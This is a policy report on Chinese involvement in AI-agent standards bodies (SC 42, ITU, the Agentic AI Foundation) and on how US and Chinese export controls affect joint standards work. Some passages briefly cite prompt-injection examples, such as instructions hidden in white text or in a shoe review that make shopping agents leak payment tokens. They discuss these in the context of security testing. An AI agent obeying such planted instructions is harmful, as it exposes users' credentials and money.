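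The word "led" can be uninformative, as in the case of TS 25568. The ballot form lists SC 42 itself as the proposer and ANSI as the secretariat, so a count of proposals by country would miss China's role. Alibaba Cloud's experts contribute to the text and are also the main drafters of a Chinese national standard on the same subject. SESEC reports that in December 2025 one of them told the mirror committee that the ISO document's technical specifications were unlikely to apply directly in China. The national version would borrow the framework but change so much that it would probably not count as an adoption. China's involvement in TS 25568 therefore scores high for drafting on the five-level scale, but its score for use in products is doubtful.

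ITU's figures need the most caution. Chinese companies' share of annual written contributions to its telecoms standards rose from 4% in 2002 to 55% in 2021, according to a study cited by the United States Studies Centre. But participants told a US government inquiry that dozens of low-quality proposals were overwhelming some groups. The Chinese state has offered companies tax credits or subsidies based on how many experts they send or proposals they submit, which would help explain the volume. The US inquiry also found little growth in China's effective influence in ISO and IEC as of 2022.

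### Who is working on agents

SC 42 had very little work on agents in late 2025. It had 61 active projects, but the examples ISO/IEC JTC 1 gives of its groups' plans mention agents only as future work. The data group intended to look at data management for agentic AI within 12 months. The use-case group planned to identify "potential projects" on agents and on people working with machines within 36 months. None of the 11 Chinese-led documents has "agent" in its title. The closest is a 2024 specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, which is relevant to the shutdown problem. The Chinese mirror committee had nine domestic documents on agents under way, so the absence of Chinese agent projects in SC 42 is not due to a lack of material.

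The pace had picked up a little by mid-2026, mostly outside SC 42. On July 31 the IEC's committee on industrial automation opened a vote on a document about uses of agents in factories, according to ISO's list of new projects (2026). SC 42's proposal on that month's list was about how to describe an AI system for certification.

Most of the formal work on agents is at ITU, in a security group called Study Group 17. ITU-T's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026) lists 25 items on agents after the group's June 2026 meeting, 17 of them new. They include a common data model for agent identity, rules for one agent calling another, and a signed statement of what an agent's operator intends it to do. One new item is a report on weaknesses in OpenClaw, an agent framework. The group had not given final approval to any of the 25.

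ITU-T names the companies behind its work items, so an outsider can see who is pushing for what. Chinese organisations support at least five of the 25:

- China Mobile, the network equipment maker ZTE, the phone maker vivo and China's industry ministry support *Security requirements and guidelines for Artificial Intelligence agent*, due in March 2027.
- China Telecom, China Mobile, vivo and the government think tank CAICT support *Security evaluation methods for Artificial Intelligence agent*, due in December 2027.
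- China Unicom and China Telecom support *Security guidelines for Artificial Intelligence agent data*, due in the second quarter of 2028.
- Alibaba, China Unicom, a Beijing telecoms university and a South Korean research institute support *Security requirements and measures for AI agent-enabled public health services*.
- China Telecom, China Mobile and ZTE submitted the *Proposed new work item on X.aaia-sec* (2026), a security framework for autonomous agents, in May. The study group took it up in June.

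Other ITU groups have started work on AI agents too. In July, Study Group 13 agreed a report on communication between AI agents in mobile networks, a year ahead of its listed date. ITU-T's *LS/i on the initiation of a new work item* (2026) records that Study Group 20 has begun work on requirements for agents that run connected devices.

This work overlaps with the IETF's. In June, Study Group 17 asked the IETF to share its plans for agents and to draw up a table matching its work to ITU's. It also proposed that the two bodies agree on a common way to identify people and agents, starting from an ITU draft. The request for plans suggests that ITU did not fully know what the IETF was doing on agents. National participation is harder to measure at the IETF because people sign up as individuals. At IEEE, there is at least a Chinese precedent in a related field. SESEC reports that a working group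 of the mirror committee has a series of IEEE standards on knowledge graphs, which store facts as linked items. China's ordinary IEEE membership also overtook Japan's and Canada's in the decade to 2023.

### ITU's initiative on trust and identity

The easiest formal group for a Chinese start-up to join is probably the *Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI*. ITU (2026) announced it on July 9 at a summit in Geneva. The group is to work on terminology, trust models, and ways to identify people and agents across systems. Anyone from an ITU member country can join for free, even if their employer is not a member, so an engineer at Moonshot would need only a user account.

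Free entry to a focus group lets a start-up attend and make technical contributions, but gives it no part in deciding on a standard. A focus group does preparatory work, and ITU-T describes this one's task as finding gaps and supporting "pre-standardization activities". Any standard would have to go through the parent group, Study Group 17, whose main meetings are for members and invited experts and whose working documents require a member login.

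Debora Comparin, a co-chair of the focus group, works on standards for the French company Thales and chairs the parent group's working party on digital identity, according to a workshop programme from ITU (2026). In November, Comparin went to the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen to learn what Chinese developers were building and how their agents could work with foreign ones. Tao (2026), in *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation*, quotes Comparin as saying "we absolutely need constructive cooperation" between the two countries. The article appeared in the state-run Global Times, which had reason to welcome that message. Still, the trip suggests that the main Chinese developers were not regular participants in ITU's identity work, since Comparin would otherwise have had less need to go.

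### Are the model developers there?

As far as public records show, most Chinese developers do not take part. The Chinese supporters of the five ITU items are three state-owned telecoms operators, two hardware makers, a ministry, a think tank, a university and Alibaba. Alibaba is the only supporter that appears among the 11 model developers in this report's opening table, and its item is about public health. The other 20 ITU items may have further Chinese supporters. The distinction between model developers and the other supporters is also not sharp, since China Telecom and vivo train their own language models.

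The evidence for SC 42 is thinner, because experts appear under their country rather than their company. Alibaba Cloud clearly contributes. Tencent and Huawei were in the 2018 delegation, and Baidu and ByteDance helped write a Chinese white paper on AI standards that year. DeepSeek and Moonshot did not exist in 2018, and SESEC's accounts of the mirror committee's two 2025 meetings don't point to a role for either. Still, either company could have an engineer in a working group today without outsiders knowing.

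The mix of participants suits some layers of an agent standard better than others. Telecoms operators have run identity systems for hundreds of millions of phone users and know a lot about revoking credentials. They are less obviously suited to writing a test of whether Qwen will follow instructions hidden in white text on a white background. None of the four supporters of the item on security evaluation makes a widely copied model, though the item will need people who know how those models fail.

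### Are formal bodies too slow for agents?

The formal bodies are almost certainly too slow to keep up with agent protocols. MCP came out while SC 42's members were still voting on whether to start TS 25568, which was still in development when MCP moved to AAIF a year later. Most of the projects on ISO's July 2026 list have a 36-month track, although some have 18 or 24. MCP's maintainers now plan releases about eight months apart, so four versions could come out during a 36-month project.

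Some national officials share the worry. The hosts of SC 42's April 2026 meeting in Singapore argued for setting standards earlier. They proposed one on benchmarking generative AI and on red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses (Galvez, 2026, *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework*). The meeting brought together more than 250 experts from over 35 countries, including China and the United States (Indiplomacy, 2026).

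Speed matters less for shared judgments, such as what to keep in a log or which purchases need a person's approval. These should not change with every software release, and three years of argument among 49 countries may be worthwhile if it produces an answer that regulators can use. The danger is that companies will settle these questions in their products before the standard is finished. A shop whose checkout is built around agents that never ask for confirmation will not want a 2029 standard that requires them to ask.

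A consortium can avoid much of the wait by submitting a finished specification. The Linux Foundation did this with SPDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software, which became an ISO/IEC standard in 2021. If AAIF, which is part of the same foundation, submitted MCP the same way, SAC could vote on it, but only after the consortium had made nearly all the design decisions.

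## Who controls the industry consortia that write agent protocols?

All eight top-tier members of AAIF, the consortium that hosts both MCP and A2A, are American companies. Four Chinese companies have bought places in the tier below, whose members shared one board seat in July 2026.

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, launched AAIF on December 9, 2025. Anthropic contributed MCP. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block contributed an agent called goose. Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg and Cloudflare backed the launch (OpenAI, 2025).

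AAIF grew from 49 members at its start to 146 by February 2026, after the first round open to other companies. It had 190 members in May, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026), then 247 in August and 305 in October. NIST joined in the October round as a non-voting member.

### What the fees buy

The Agentic AI Foundation has three paid tiers and a free one:

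| Tier | Dues for existing Linux Foundation members | Governing Board | Working groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000; eight places, all taken | One guaranteed seat each | Can join and chair |
| Gold | $200,000 | Can nominate someone for a shared, elected seat | Can join and chair |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on headcount | No seat | Can join and propose new groups |
| Associate (non-profits, universities and governments) | Free | No seat | Can propose new groups |

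Companies that don't yet belong to the Linux Foundation pay more. A start-up with 300 employees would pay $20,000 for Silver membership. A well-funded AI lab can easily afford that, but Platinum places are not for sale.

The Governing Board of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) sets the foundation's strategy and policy. An earlier version of AAIF's *Members* page also promised Platinum members influence over the budget and the approval of new projects. In July 2026, the *Governing Board* page listed eight people. Seven came from Platinum members: AWS (which holds the chair), Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Cloudflare, Anthropic and Bloomberg. The page listed nobody from Block, although Block's membership entitles it to a seat. The eighth person, Zhong Wu of the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, represented all the Gold members.

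Gold members get few votes relative to the fees they pay. At list prices, the 32 companies that joined as Gold members in 2026 pay a total of $6.4 million, while the eight Platinum members pay a total of $2.8 million.

A separate Technical Committee reviews new projects. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026), by the board's chair, reports that the board gave each Platinum member one seat on the committee. The Agentic AI Foundation's July 2026 list still showed the same eight companies, with Anthropic as chair and Microsoft as co-chair. Before a project goes to the board, it needs votes from more than half of all committee members, or at least five of the eight, according to the foundation's *Project Proposals*. Anyone can watch the committee's meetings, held every two weeks, so Huawei's engineers can follow the discussion, but they have no vote.

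The working groups are more open, because paying members of every tier can take part, although the chairs come from the Platinum and Gold tiers. AAIF began with seven groups, on subjects including identity and trust, security and privacy, agentic commerce, and regulation, where MCP and A2A leave the most undecided. Alibaba could in principle lead the group on agent identity without a board seat. However, the groups can only make proposals, which go to the board and the Technical Committee.

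### Who decides what goes into a protocol

Each AAIF project's maintainers, not the board, review proposed changes and decide which to accept. When MCP joined AAIF, its maintainers announced that the project would keep control of its technical direction. MCP's rules at the time gave maintainer posts to individuals and reserved none for companies, so an engineer at Moonshot could become an MCP maintainer even if Moonshot never paid AAIF anything.

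Contributors usually become maintainers by doing useful work for a long time. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) advises newcomers to use one of its projects, "find the friction, and fix something". This favours people who were involved from the start. David Soria Parra of Anthropic, who co-created MCP, is a lead maintainer. OpenAI's Nick Cooper is a core maintainer and also sits on AAIF's board, so the board and the projects are less separate than the rules suggest.

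It is unclear how much of MCP or A2A Chinese engineers write. The Agentic AI Foundation's (AAIF's) ten projects have 154 maintainers, and 7,027 people contributed code in the first year, according to the foundation's *AAIF turns one*. These totals are not broken down by employer or country. Someone could try to count from the public code records, but many contributors use personal accounts, and counting changes would give a corrected typo the same weight as a new way to authorise payments.

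### Where the Chinese members stand

Huawei and the computer maker Lenovo joined the Agentic AI Foundation as Gold members in February (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Huawei was then on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which meant that exports of US technology to it generally needed a licence. Alibaba joined in August (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members*, 2026).

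Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, joined in the October round (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Ant, which also develops its own models, promised to contribute its experience with communication between agents and with user-authorised tasks, which is close to what the shoe purchase needs. Shanghai Droi Technology joined as a Silver member in the same round, and the Chinese University of Hong Kong joined as an Associate.

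At least four of the 32 Gold members that joined in 2026 are Chinese companies, a respectable share for a consortium that started with American companies in all its top places. But only two of them, Alibaba and Huawei, are among the 11 developers most relevant to agent standards. The other nine, DeepSeek, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Meituan, do not appear among the new members announced in February, August or October. Those three rounds brought in about 70% of the membership, so all nine are probably absent.

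Their absence is weak evidence that anyone excluded them. Meta doesn't appear in those three rounds either, and the published membership terms contain no nationality rule. Any of the nine could have its own reasons for not joining.

The absence of a Chinese company among AAIF's Platinum members is harder to interpret. Chinese companies hold senior positions in other Linux Foundation organisations. Alibaba Cloud is a Platinum member of the PyTorch Foundation, which looks after software widely used to train AI models, and a ZTE manager sits on the Governing Board of LF AI & Data. The Linux Foundation evidently has no general policy against giving Chinese companies such positions.

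Timing may better explain Huawei's Gold membership. AAIF filled all eight Platinum places at its launch, two months before Huawei joined, and Visa and JPMorgan Chase could also join only as Gold members. It is unclear whether the founders approached any Chinese company before the launch. If they did not, their choice of business partners in 2025 has created a lasting difference in votes, because the Platinum tier is closed.

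### Alibaba's OpenSandbox

The clearest Chinese contribution to AAIF so far is OpenSandbox, Alibaba's software for running agents in isolation. AAIF accepted it on October 22, 2026, along with projects from Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

OpenSandbox addresses incompatibility between sandbox providers. Many providers have their own commands for creating, using and deleting a sandbox, so an agent built for one needs changes before it can work with another. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The Sandbox as an Agent Primitive* (2026) describes a common set of commands in two parts. One part is for managing the sandbox, including creating, pausing and deleting it. The other is for actions inside it, such as running code and changing files.

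Suppose the Lyon firm's shopping agent writes a short program to compare shoe prices. With OpenSandbox, it would run the program like this:

1. The agent asks an OpenSandbox server for a sandbox with certain settings.
2. The server creates one using Docker or Kubernetes, two common systems for running software in separate containers.
3. The agent sends the price program to a small piece of software inside the sandbox, which runs it and returns the result.
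4. The server deletes the sandbox when the job is done or its time runs out.

The firm could later switch from Docker to Kubernetes without rewriting the agent. OpenSandbox's common interface would be a sensible start, but it would not specify which websites the agent should be able to reach or give the shop in Oregon any proof that the sandbox was secure.

The approval is good evidence against a blanket exclusion. If the Technical Committee still had its July membership, at least five American companies voted to accept Alibaba's project. Alibaba had to give up sole control over OpenSandbox's future. Xiaobin Xu, who heads its development infrastructure, said the company did not want that future "to be defined by a single company". The arrangement also seems politically acceptable in China, since Tao's report from Wuzhen for the state-run Global Times presented OpenSandbox as an example of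 common technical rules.

Other Chinese developers could follow more easily now that the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) has relaxed its entry rules. Manik Surtani, its chief technology officer, describes the change in AAIF's *Catch Them Early*. Projects previously needed wide use in production. They can now enter an early phase, called Sandbox, with working software, a named maintainer, and either some outside interest or a credible argument that people need them.

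The project then has 12 months to apply for the next phase, Growth. To qualify, it needs two unaffiliated organisations using it in production, code from at least two organisations over six months, and a growth plan sponsored by a committee member. Under the test as Surtani describes it, two Chinese companies could meet the first two conditions without any foreign users. Based on the committee's July membership, the sponsor would have to come from an American company.

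The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) has also gone to China to meet developers. Engineers from Ant Group, Alibaba, ZTE and Huawei spoke at a Shanghai meetup on July 23, according to the foundation. It also scheduled a China edition of its main conference for September. Engineers in China can attend these events without a visa or a flight to San Jose. Attending doesn't give them a vote, but engineers who know the maintainers will probably find it easier to get a proposal taken seriously.

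### A2A's separate start

A2A had a different set of founders. Google gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation in June 2025. *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) lists AWS, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as the companies that set up the project. All are American except SAP, which is German. IBM merged a competing protocol into A2A in August 2025. By April 2026, more than 150 organisations supported A2A (Linux Foundation, *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*, 2026).

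No Chinese company was among the founders, but two have put A2A into products on a large scale. Huawei uses it to connect Celia, its phones' built-in assistant, with the agents inside other companies' apps. Tencent's messaging app WeChat uses it to work with assistants from Huawei and other phone makers, so users can ask the assistant to send a message or start a video call. Both examples come from the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Tencent has therefore reached adoption on the five-level scale, but it has no known part in decisions about the protocol.

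When A2A moved to AAIF in August 2026, it came under a board on which only three of A2A's seven founders (AWS, Google and Microsoft) have guaranteed seats. Mazin Gilbert, AAIF's executive director, told Axios (*Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026) that companies want all agent technologies to be open, not just one protocol. Having these technologies in one place is convenient for users, but it also means that a company not represented on AAIF's board has no board-level say in MCP, A2A or the other eight projects.

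### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a smaller industry group that works on the safety of the most capable AI models. It does not write agent protocols, but its members could shape shared safety tests long before a formal committee votes on any. Its six members are all American companies: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta, which joined in 2024.

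The Forum's founding announcement required members to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety, and be willing to support the Forum's joint work. Alibaba or DeepSeek could make a good case that they meet the first condition. The second depends on what counts as a strong commitment, so the existing members have much more discretion than AAIF has over a Silver applicant that can pay the fee. The conditions don't exclude Chinese companies by nationality. None of those six members is Chinese, but that doesn't show that a Chinese company applied.

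### How much do the seats matter?

The best argument that board seats are secondary is that Tencent did not need one to build A2A into WeChat. Anyone can read the protocols, write software for them and propose changes, and AAIF accepted OpenSandbox without a Chinese vote on the committee. Even basic design choices can change, as when MCP's maintainers dropped the compulsory opening handshake in July. A company that strongly dislikes a decision can also fork the protocol into a separate version that it controls.

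A company loses more by forking a protocol than by forking most software, because a protocol is only useful if others use it too. Suppose Alibaba made its own version of A2A with different rules for signing agent cards. A shop in Oregon that used the ordinary version would reject the signatures, and Alibaba's agents would lose the sale. Surtani, who wants companies to join early, says, "Participation is cheaper now than a fork later." The drawbacks of forking also give the companies that joined first an advantage over later ones.

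That advantage is small for message formats, which late entrants can implement with little more than programming time, and larger for decisions about trust. If most A2A software came to rely on a few American catalogues to find agents, a Chinese developer would need its agents listed there, and good code would not guarantee a listing.

Certification could make board seats even more valuable. AAIF plans to add conformance and certification programmes in 2027. The board may decide how to run and fund these programmes, while the maintainers keep control of MCP's wording. A company that failed certification could still use MCP, but banks and shops might stop accepting its agents.

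Board seats probably matter little to a developer that only wants its model to call tools, but considerably more to Alibaba and Ant Group, whose shopping and payment businesses depend on other companies trusting their agents. Their most promising route to influence for now is through the working groups and maintainer posts, because the four Chinese Gold members are too few to elect a board representative by themselves. Even if their candidate won the shared seat, that representative would have one vote against as many as eight from the Platinum members.

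## Do export controls and blacklists stop companies from writing standards together?

Huawei can sit on standards committees under US export controls, and it belongs to AAIF, but the controls limit what other members may tell it. After 2019, that limit kept some American companies quiet in standards meetings, until the US government exempted most standards work in 2024. Sharing security findings privately is still legally risky. China has now drafted its own controls, which could restrict what Chinese engineers contribute.

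### How an export rule reaches a meeting

The Entity List is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most commercial goods, software and technical information of US origin. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the list and can add an organisation if specific facts give reasonable cause to believe that it threatens US national security or foreign policy interests. Anyone who wants to send a listed organisation an item covered by the regulations generally needs a licence.

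The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) points out that the "technology" covered by export controls includes spoken communication. If a Cisco engineer described an unpublished method for revoking an agent's credentials while a Huawei engineer was in the room, the description could count as an export to Huawei unless an exemption applied.

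The US government put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List on May 16, 2019, and added 46 more affiliates that August. American companies couldn't tell which remarks in a standards meeting now needed a licence. That uncertainty undermined their participation in standards work, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Levels Playing Field to Support U.S. Stakeholder Participation* (2022). Huawei's engineers could still attend and speak, because the law restricted what other people could tell them.

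The IEEE ran into the same problem with its journals. In late May 2019 it told editors not to use Huawei employees as reviewers or editors, because reviewers see unpublished technical work. Chinese scientists protested, and the IEEE dropped the restriction within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. The restriction applied to papers rather than standards, but it shows that an organisation can exclude people on its lawyers' advice before any regulator asks it to.

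### Four attempts to fix the problem

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first addressed standards work on May 22, 2019, six days after adding Huawei to its Entity List. It issued a temporary licence that allowed certain dealings with the company, including those needed to develop 5G standards in a "duly recognized standards body". In August, BIS removed the part about 5G because it considered existing rules sufficient. It also posted, and later withdrew, an advisory opinion on what counted as published information. The licence expired in August 2020.

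The second attempt, in June 2020, let companies share some technology with Huawei and its listed affiliates without a licence if they did so to develop or revise a standard in a "standards organization". It covered only the least sensitive technology. One category was EAR99, the label for items that the regulations cover but the Commerce Control List doesn't name. The other was technology on that list only for anti-terrorism reasons, which is usually controlled only slightly more strictly than EAR99.

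Most of the 22 relevant comments that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received said the Huawei rule left companies uncertain, because Huawei was only one of the listed organisations they might meet. The rule didn't cover SenseTime and iFlytek, which were in China's delegation to SC 42's first meeting and were added to the Entity List in October 2019. American engineers also couldn't easily check who was listening, because standards groups often don't require participants to declare an employer. BIS's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024) reports that American companies stopped sharing information in some meetings. Standards bodies also began to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings.

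In September 2022, BIS extended the exemption to the rest of the Entity List and added low-level software and some encryption technology. It also replaced its definition of qualifying organisations with a definition of "standards-related activity". Participants had to intend to publish the resulting standard.

This third version lifted only the licence requirement under the main Entity List provision, but BIS had listed more than 400 organisations under other provisions since June 2020. Companies also thought the wording covered work before a standard was published but perhaps not afterwards, when most conformance testing takes place. One commenter expected its legal department to forbid staff to attend any meeting that a listed company might join.

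Under the July 2024 rule, technology and software that meet certain conditions are no longer "subject to the EAR" when someone releases them for standards work. An American company therefore doesn't have to check every participant against the various lists, but it does have to know what it is sharing and why. BIS justified the change on national security grounds, arguing that losing American influence over standards was far more dangerous than letting listed companies see low-level technology.

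### The 2024 conditions

Section 734.10(b) of the regulations now sets three tests:

1. The release must be for a standards-related activity, meaning the development, adoption or application of a standard. This includes revising, interpreting and implementing one, as well as conformity assessment. A standard is any document that gives rules, guidelines or product characteristics "for common and repeated use".
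2. The technology or software must be EAR99, controlled for anti-terrorism reasons only, or within certain categories of encryption.
3. The standard must already be published, or the participants must intend to publish it.

A standard can count as published even if it costs money or is available only to members, as long as anyone interested can pay and join. The law firm Wiley stresses in *Commerce Department Removes Key Export Control Barriers for U.S. Industry Participants* (2024) that more sensitive technology remains subject to export controls whatever its purpose, as does military technology under separate rules.

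The definition appears to be unchanged since then. The Bureau of Industry and Security corrected the rule a week after publishing it, but only to restore wording elsewhere in the regulations that it had accidentally overwritten. As of February 2026, the bureau seems to have issued nothing else under the same docket. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) lists the notable export-control developments from January 2025 to June 2026, and none concerns standards.

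The rule has been stable, but it is less secure than it looks. It is still an "interim final" rule, which has full legal force but was meant to be open to revision after comments. BIS issued it without advance notice, as US export law allows, and could presumably narrow it the same way.

### A comment, a code contribution and a test result

The clearest case is a comment on a draft in SC 42. Suppose an American expert, on a call with a Huawei expert, tells the group drafting TS 25568 that its text on hidden instructions is too vague and suggests a better paragraph. The American needs no licence, because the group intends to publish the document and general advice on managing AI risks is very likely EAR99. One commenter was worried that ISO sells its standards and restricts copying, but the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that the new rule made it unnecessary to rewrite the definition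 of "published" for copyrighted standards. An expert who illustrated the same point with a controlled chip design would need a licence.

A public code contribution to MCP is at least as safe. The regulations generally don't cover software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, whatever its purpose. Code posted by an Alibaba engineer is also going to the United States, so a US export rule has little to control. American maintainers send technology the other way when they reply, but mostly on public pages. If they privately discuss a coming version of MCP with a Huawei engineer, the 2024 rule should allow that conversation too, since they intend to publish the result.

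AAIF almost certainly doesn't need official recognition for any of this. Since 2022 the test has applied to the activity, and in 2024 BIS declined to add a special category for consensus standards bodies because it saw no need for one. The MCP and A2A specifications fit the definition of a standard, and anyone can read them. AAIF's closed Platinum tier shouldn't matter either, because the publication test applies to the finished standard. The certification programme planned for 2027 would be conformity assessment, which the rule names.

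However, not everything members say at an AAIF meeting is protected. A board member who described an unreleased product to Huawei during a coffee break would need another legal basis for doing so, because the conversation wouldn't be about a standard.

It is unclear when companies need a licence to exchange unpublished security test results privately. Suppose OpenAI finds a sentence that makes shopping agents give away payment tokens, and wants to warn Huawei before publishing it. If the two companies are trying out a draft security test that they intend to publish, they probably don't need a licence. If OpenAI only wants Huawei to repair its agent, the exchange doesn't involve a standard. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2022 that one-on-one discussions unrelated to standards work would still require a licence, and the 2024 rule still exempts only exchanges connected to a standard.

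A similar situation came up in comments on the 2022 rule, when one commenter asked BIS to cover "plugfests", where competitors connect unreleased products, usually in confidence, to find out why they don't work together. BIS said it agreed with most of the comments on the definition and extended the rule to cover work on published standards, but it didn't mention plugfests in its reply. There is now a good argument that the rule protects a private session to make two MCP products work together, but a much weaker one that it protects a session to find weaknesses in a competitor's model.

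The second test can also cause problems. The US controls some software for breaking into computers on national security grounds, so a company couldn't rely on the standards rule to share it, even for a published security test. A sentence hidden in a shoe review hardly counts as that kind of software, but an automated system that generates and delivers thousands of attacks might.

Publishing the results first would usually solve the legal problem, but it would also show thieves the flaw before anyone had fixed it. The restriction can harm American users too. One commenter on the 2022 rule warned that if large blacklisted companies were shut out of standards work, they might keep the vulnerabilities they found to themselves. The rules therefore barely affect message formats in an agent standard, and cause the most difficulty for security testing and incident reporting.

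### Which developers are on which list

The legal risk of a private exchange also depends on which Chinese company receives the information. If Moonshot isn't on the Entity List, an American company can usually send it EAR99 test results without a licence. The same results might need one for Huawei. The main US measures affecting the 11 leading developers are these:

| Measure | What it restricts | Developers affected |
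|---|---|---|
| Entity List, Commerce Department | Sending them items covered by the EAR without a licence | Huawei (since 2019), Zhipu (since January 2025) and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba (since November 2026) |
| "Chinese military companies" list, Pentagon | Pentagon contracts with them | Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent |
| Removal order, Department of Homeland Security | Buying or keeping their products in civilian agencies | DeepSeek |
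| Law on intelligence agencies | Using the DeepSeek app on those agencies' national security systems | DeepSeek |

The other five, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Xiaomi and Meituan, seem to be on none of these lists.

The Entity List entry for Apex Enterprise Solutions doesn't stop an American engineer from working with Alibaba's Qwen team, because it names Apex rather than Alibaba. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) identifies Apex, one of seven companies that Commerce added in November, as an Alibaba subsidiary. According to the news site Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), Commerce acted because of a risk that advanced chips would reach unauthorised users, but didn't say in the rule that this had happened. Applications to supply the seven companies face a presumption of denial.

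A company's ownership can still complicate collaboration. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule that would extend Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It later suspended the rule until November 9, 2026, with the possibility of an extension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). When the rule applies, an American company must check who owns a Chinese partner as well as whether the partner itself is listed. The rule extends restrictions from parent companies to their subsidiaries, so Apex's listing wouldn't affect Alibaba. The standards exemption would still cover qualifying releases to any newly restricted company.

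*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports, citing Reuters, that a government committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List in 2025, but the Trump administration held off to avoid a confrontation with Beijing. If DeepSeek were listed, it could still comment on MCP or discuss a draft in SC 42, but private security work with American companies would be much harder. A cautious company might avoid starting a joint project that a listing could interrupt.

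The Pentagon's list has even less bearing on standards meetings. Since June 30, 2026, US law has barred the Pentagon from signing contracts with the listed companies, and a ban on buying their products through third parties takes effect a year later. Neither ban stops private companies from working with them. *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026) reports that Alibaba and Baidu reject the label, and that the listed companies fear for their reputations and expect tougher sanctions.

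The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) explains each company's listing in one or two sentences. It lists Alibaba and Baidu partly for affiliation with China's industry ministry, but doesn't say what that affiliation consists of. A Chinese company can hardly avoid the ministry if it wants to work on AI standards in ISO, because the ministry's institute runs the secretariat of the domestic committee. Nothing in the notice suggests that standards work led to either listing, but because the notice is vague about affiliation, companies have little idea which contacts with the ministry are safe.

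The Pentagon's list also includes the three state-owned telecoms operators that support most of the Chinese items on agents at ITU, and this hasn't stopped their work there. Alibaba joined AAIF in August, two months after the Pentagon listed it. Of the 11 developers, only Alibaba and Huawei are known to be AAIF members, and both are on the list. None of the five developers that appear to be unlisted is known to have joined. Blacklists may discourage some companies, but they are a poor explanation for most of the absences.

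### The order to remove DeepSeek

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) signed its order against DeepSeek on July 24, 2026, and published it only on October 20. Nagle (2026), in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, notes the delay. The order rests on a 2018 law about security risks in government purchasing. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) quotes the Federal Register notice, which gives civilian agencies two instructions:

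- They must exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from purchasing, including from lists of approved products.
- They must remove those products from their IT systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations".

Agencies had 60 days to request an exception in writing, and they had to give a compelling reason, such as harm to an essential task. The order excludes national security systems, but a separate law, summarised by ETO AGORA, covers those belonging to the intelligence agencies.

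DHS's main argument is that whatever a government employee types into DeepSeek's app could end up with Chinese intelligence, because the company's servers are in China, where the state has broad powers to access private companies' systems. DHS adds that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The first argument is much weaker for an open-weight model that an agency runs on its own computers, since the prompts can stay on those computers. But the order's reference to third-party products seems broad enough to cover such a model.

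The federal order still allows private companies and individuals to use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The shop in Oregon could run its sales agent on a DeepSeek model without violating the order, although it might lose a federal agency as a customer. On the five-level scale, the order limits adoption in products but does not restrict attendance or voting.

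It is less clear how the restrictions apply to technical contributions. If a DeepSeek engineer wrote part of a widely used MCP library, a supplier to the government might wonder whether its own software now used a "DeepSeek implementation". That would be a strained reading for a few lines of public code that American maintainers had reviewed. But the supplier would risk more by guessing wrong than by asking the maintainers to replace the lines, and the maintainers might do so to avoid an argument.

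The order could also hinder government testing. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so the order presumably applies to it. NIST would probably need an exception to include an agent built on DeepSeek in its planned laboratory demonstration of agent identity. Without such an agent, the demonstration could still show that credentials work, but it would leave out a family of models that many foreign agents use.

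### China's draft controls

China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16, 2026, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would restrict the deployment of AI models abroad if they contain a listed technology, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would not restrict foreign customers' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces.

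The draft does not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Other exports of open-source technology would get simplified licensing. The ministry says most AI technologies could still be exported freely. One example it gives of what it wants to control is software that can write and modify malicious programs by itself. Consultation closed on November 15, but exporters have had to register certain technology transfers since the day of the proposal and must continue to do so until final rules take effect.

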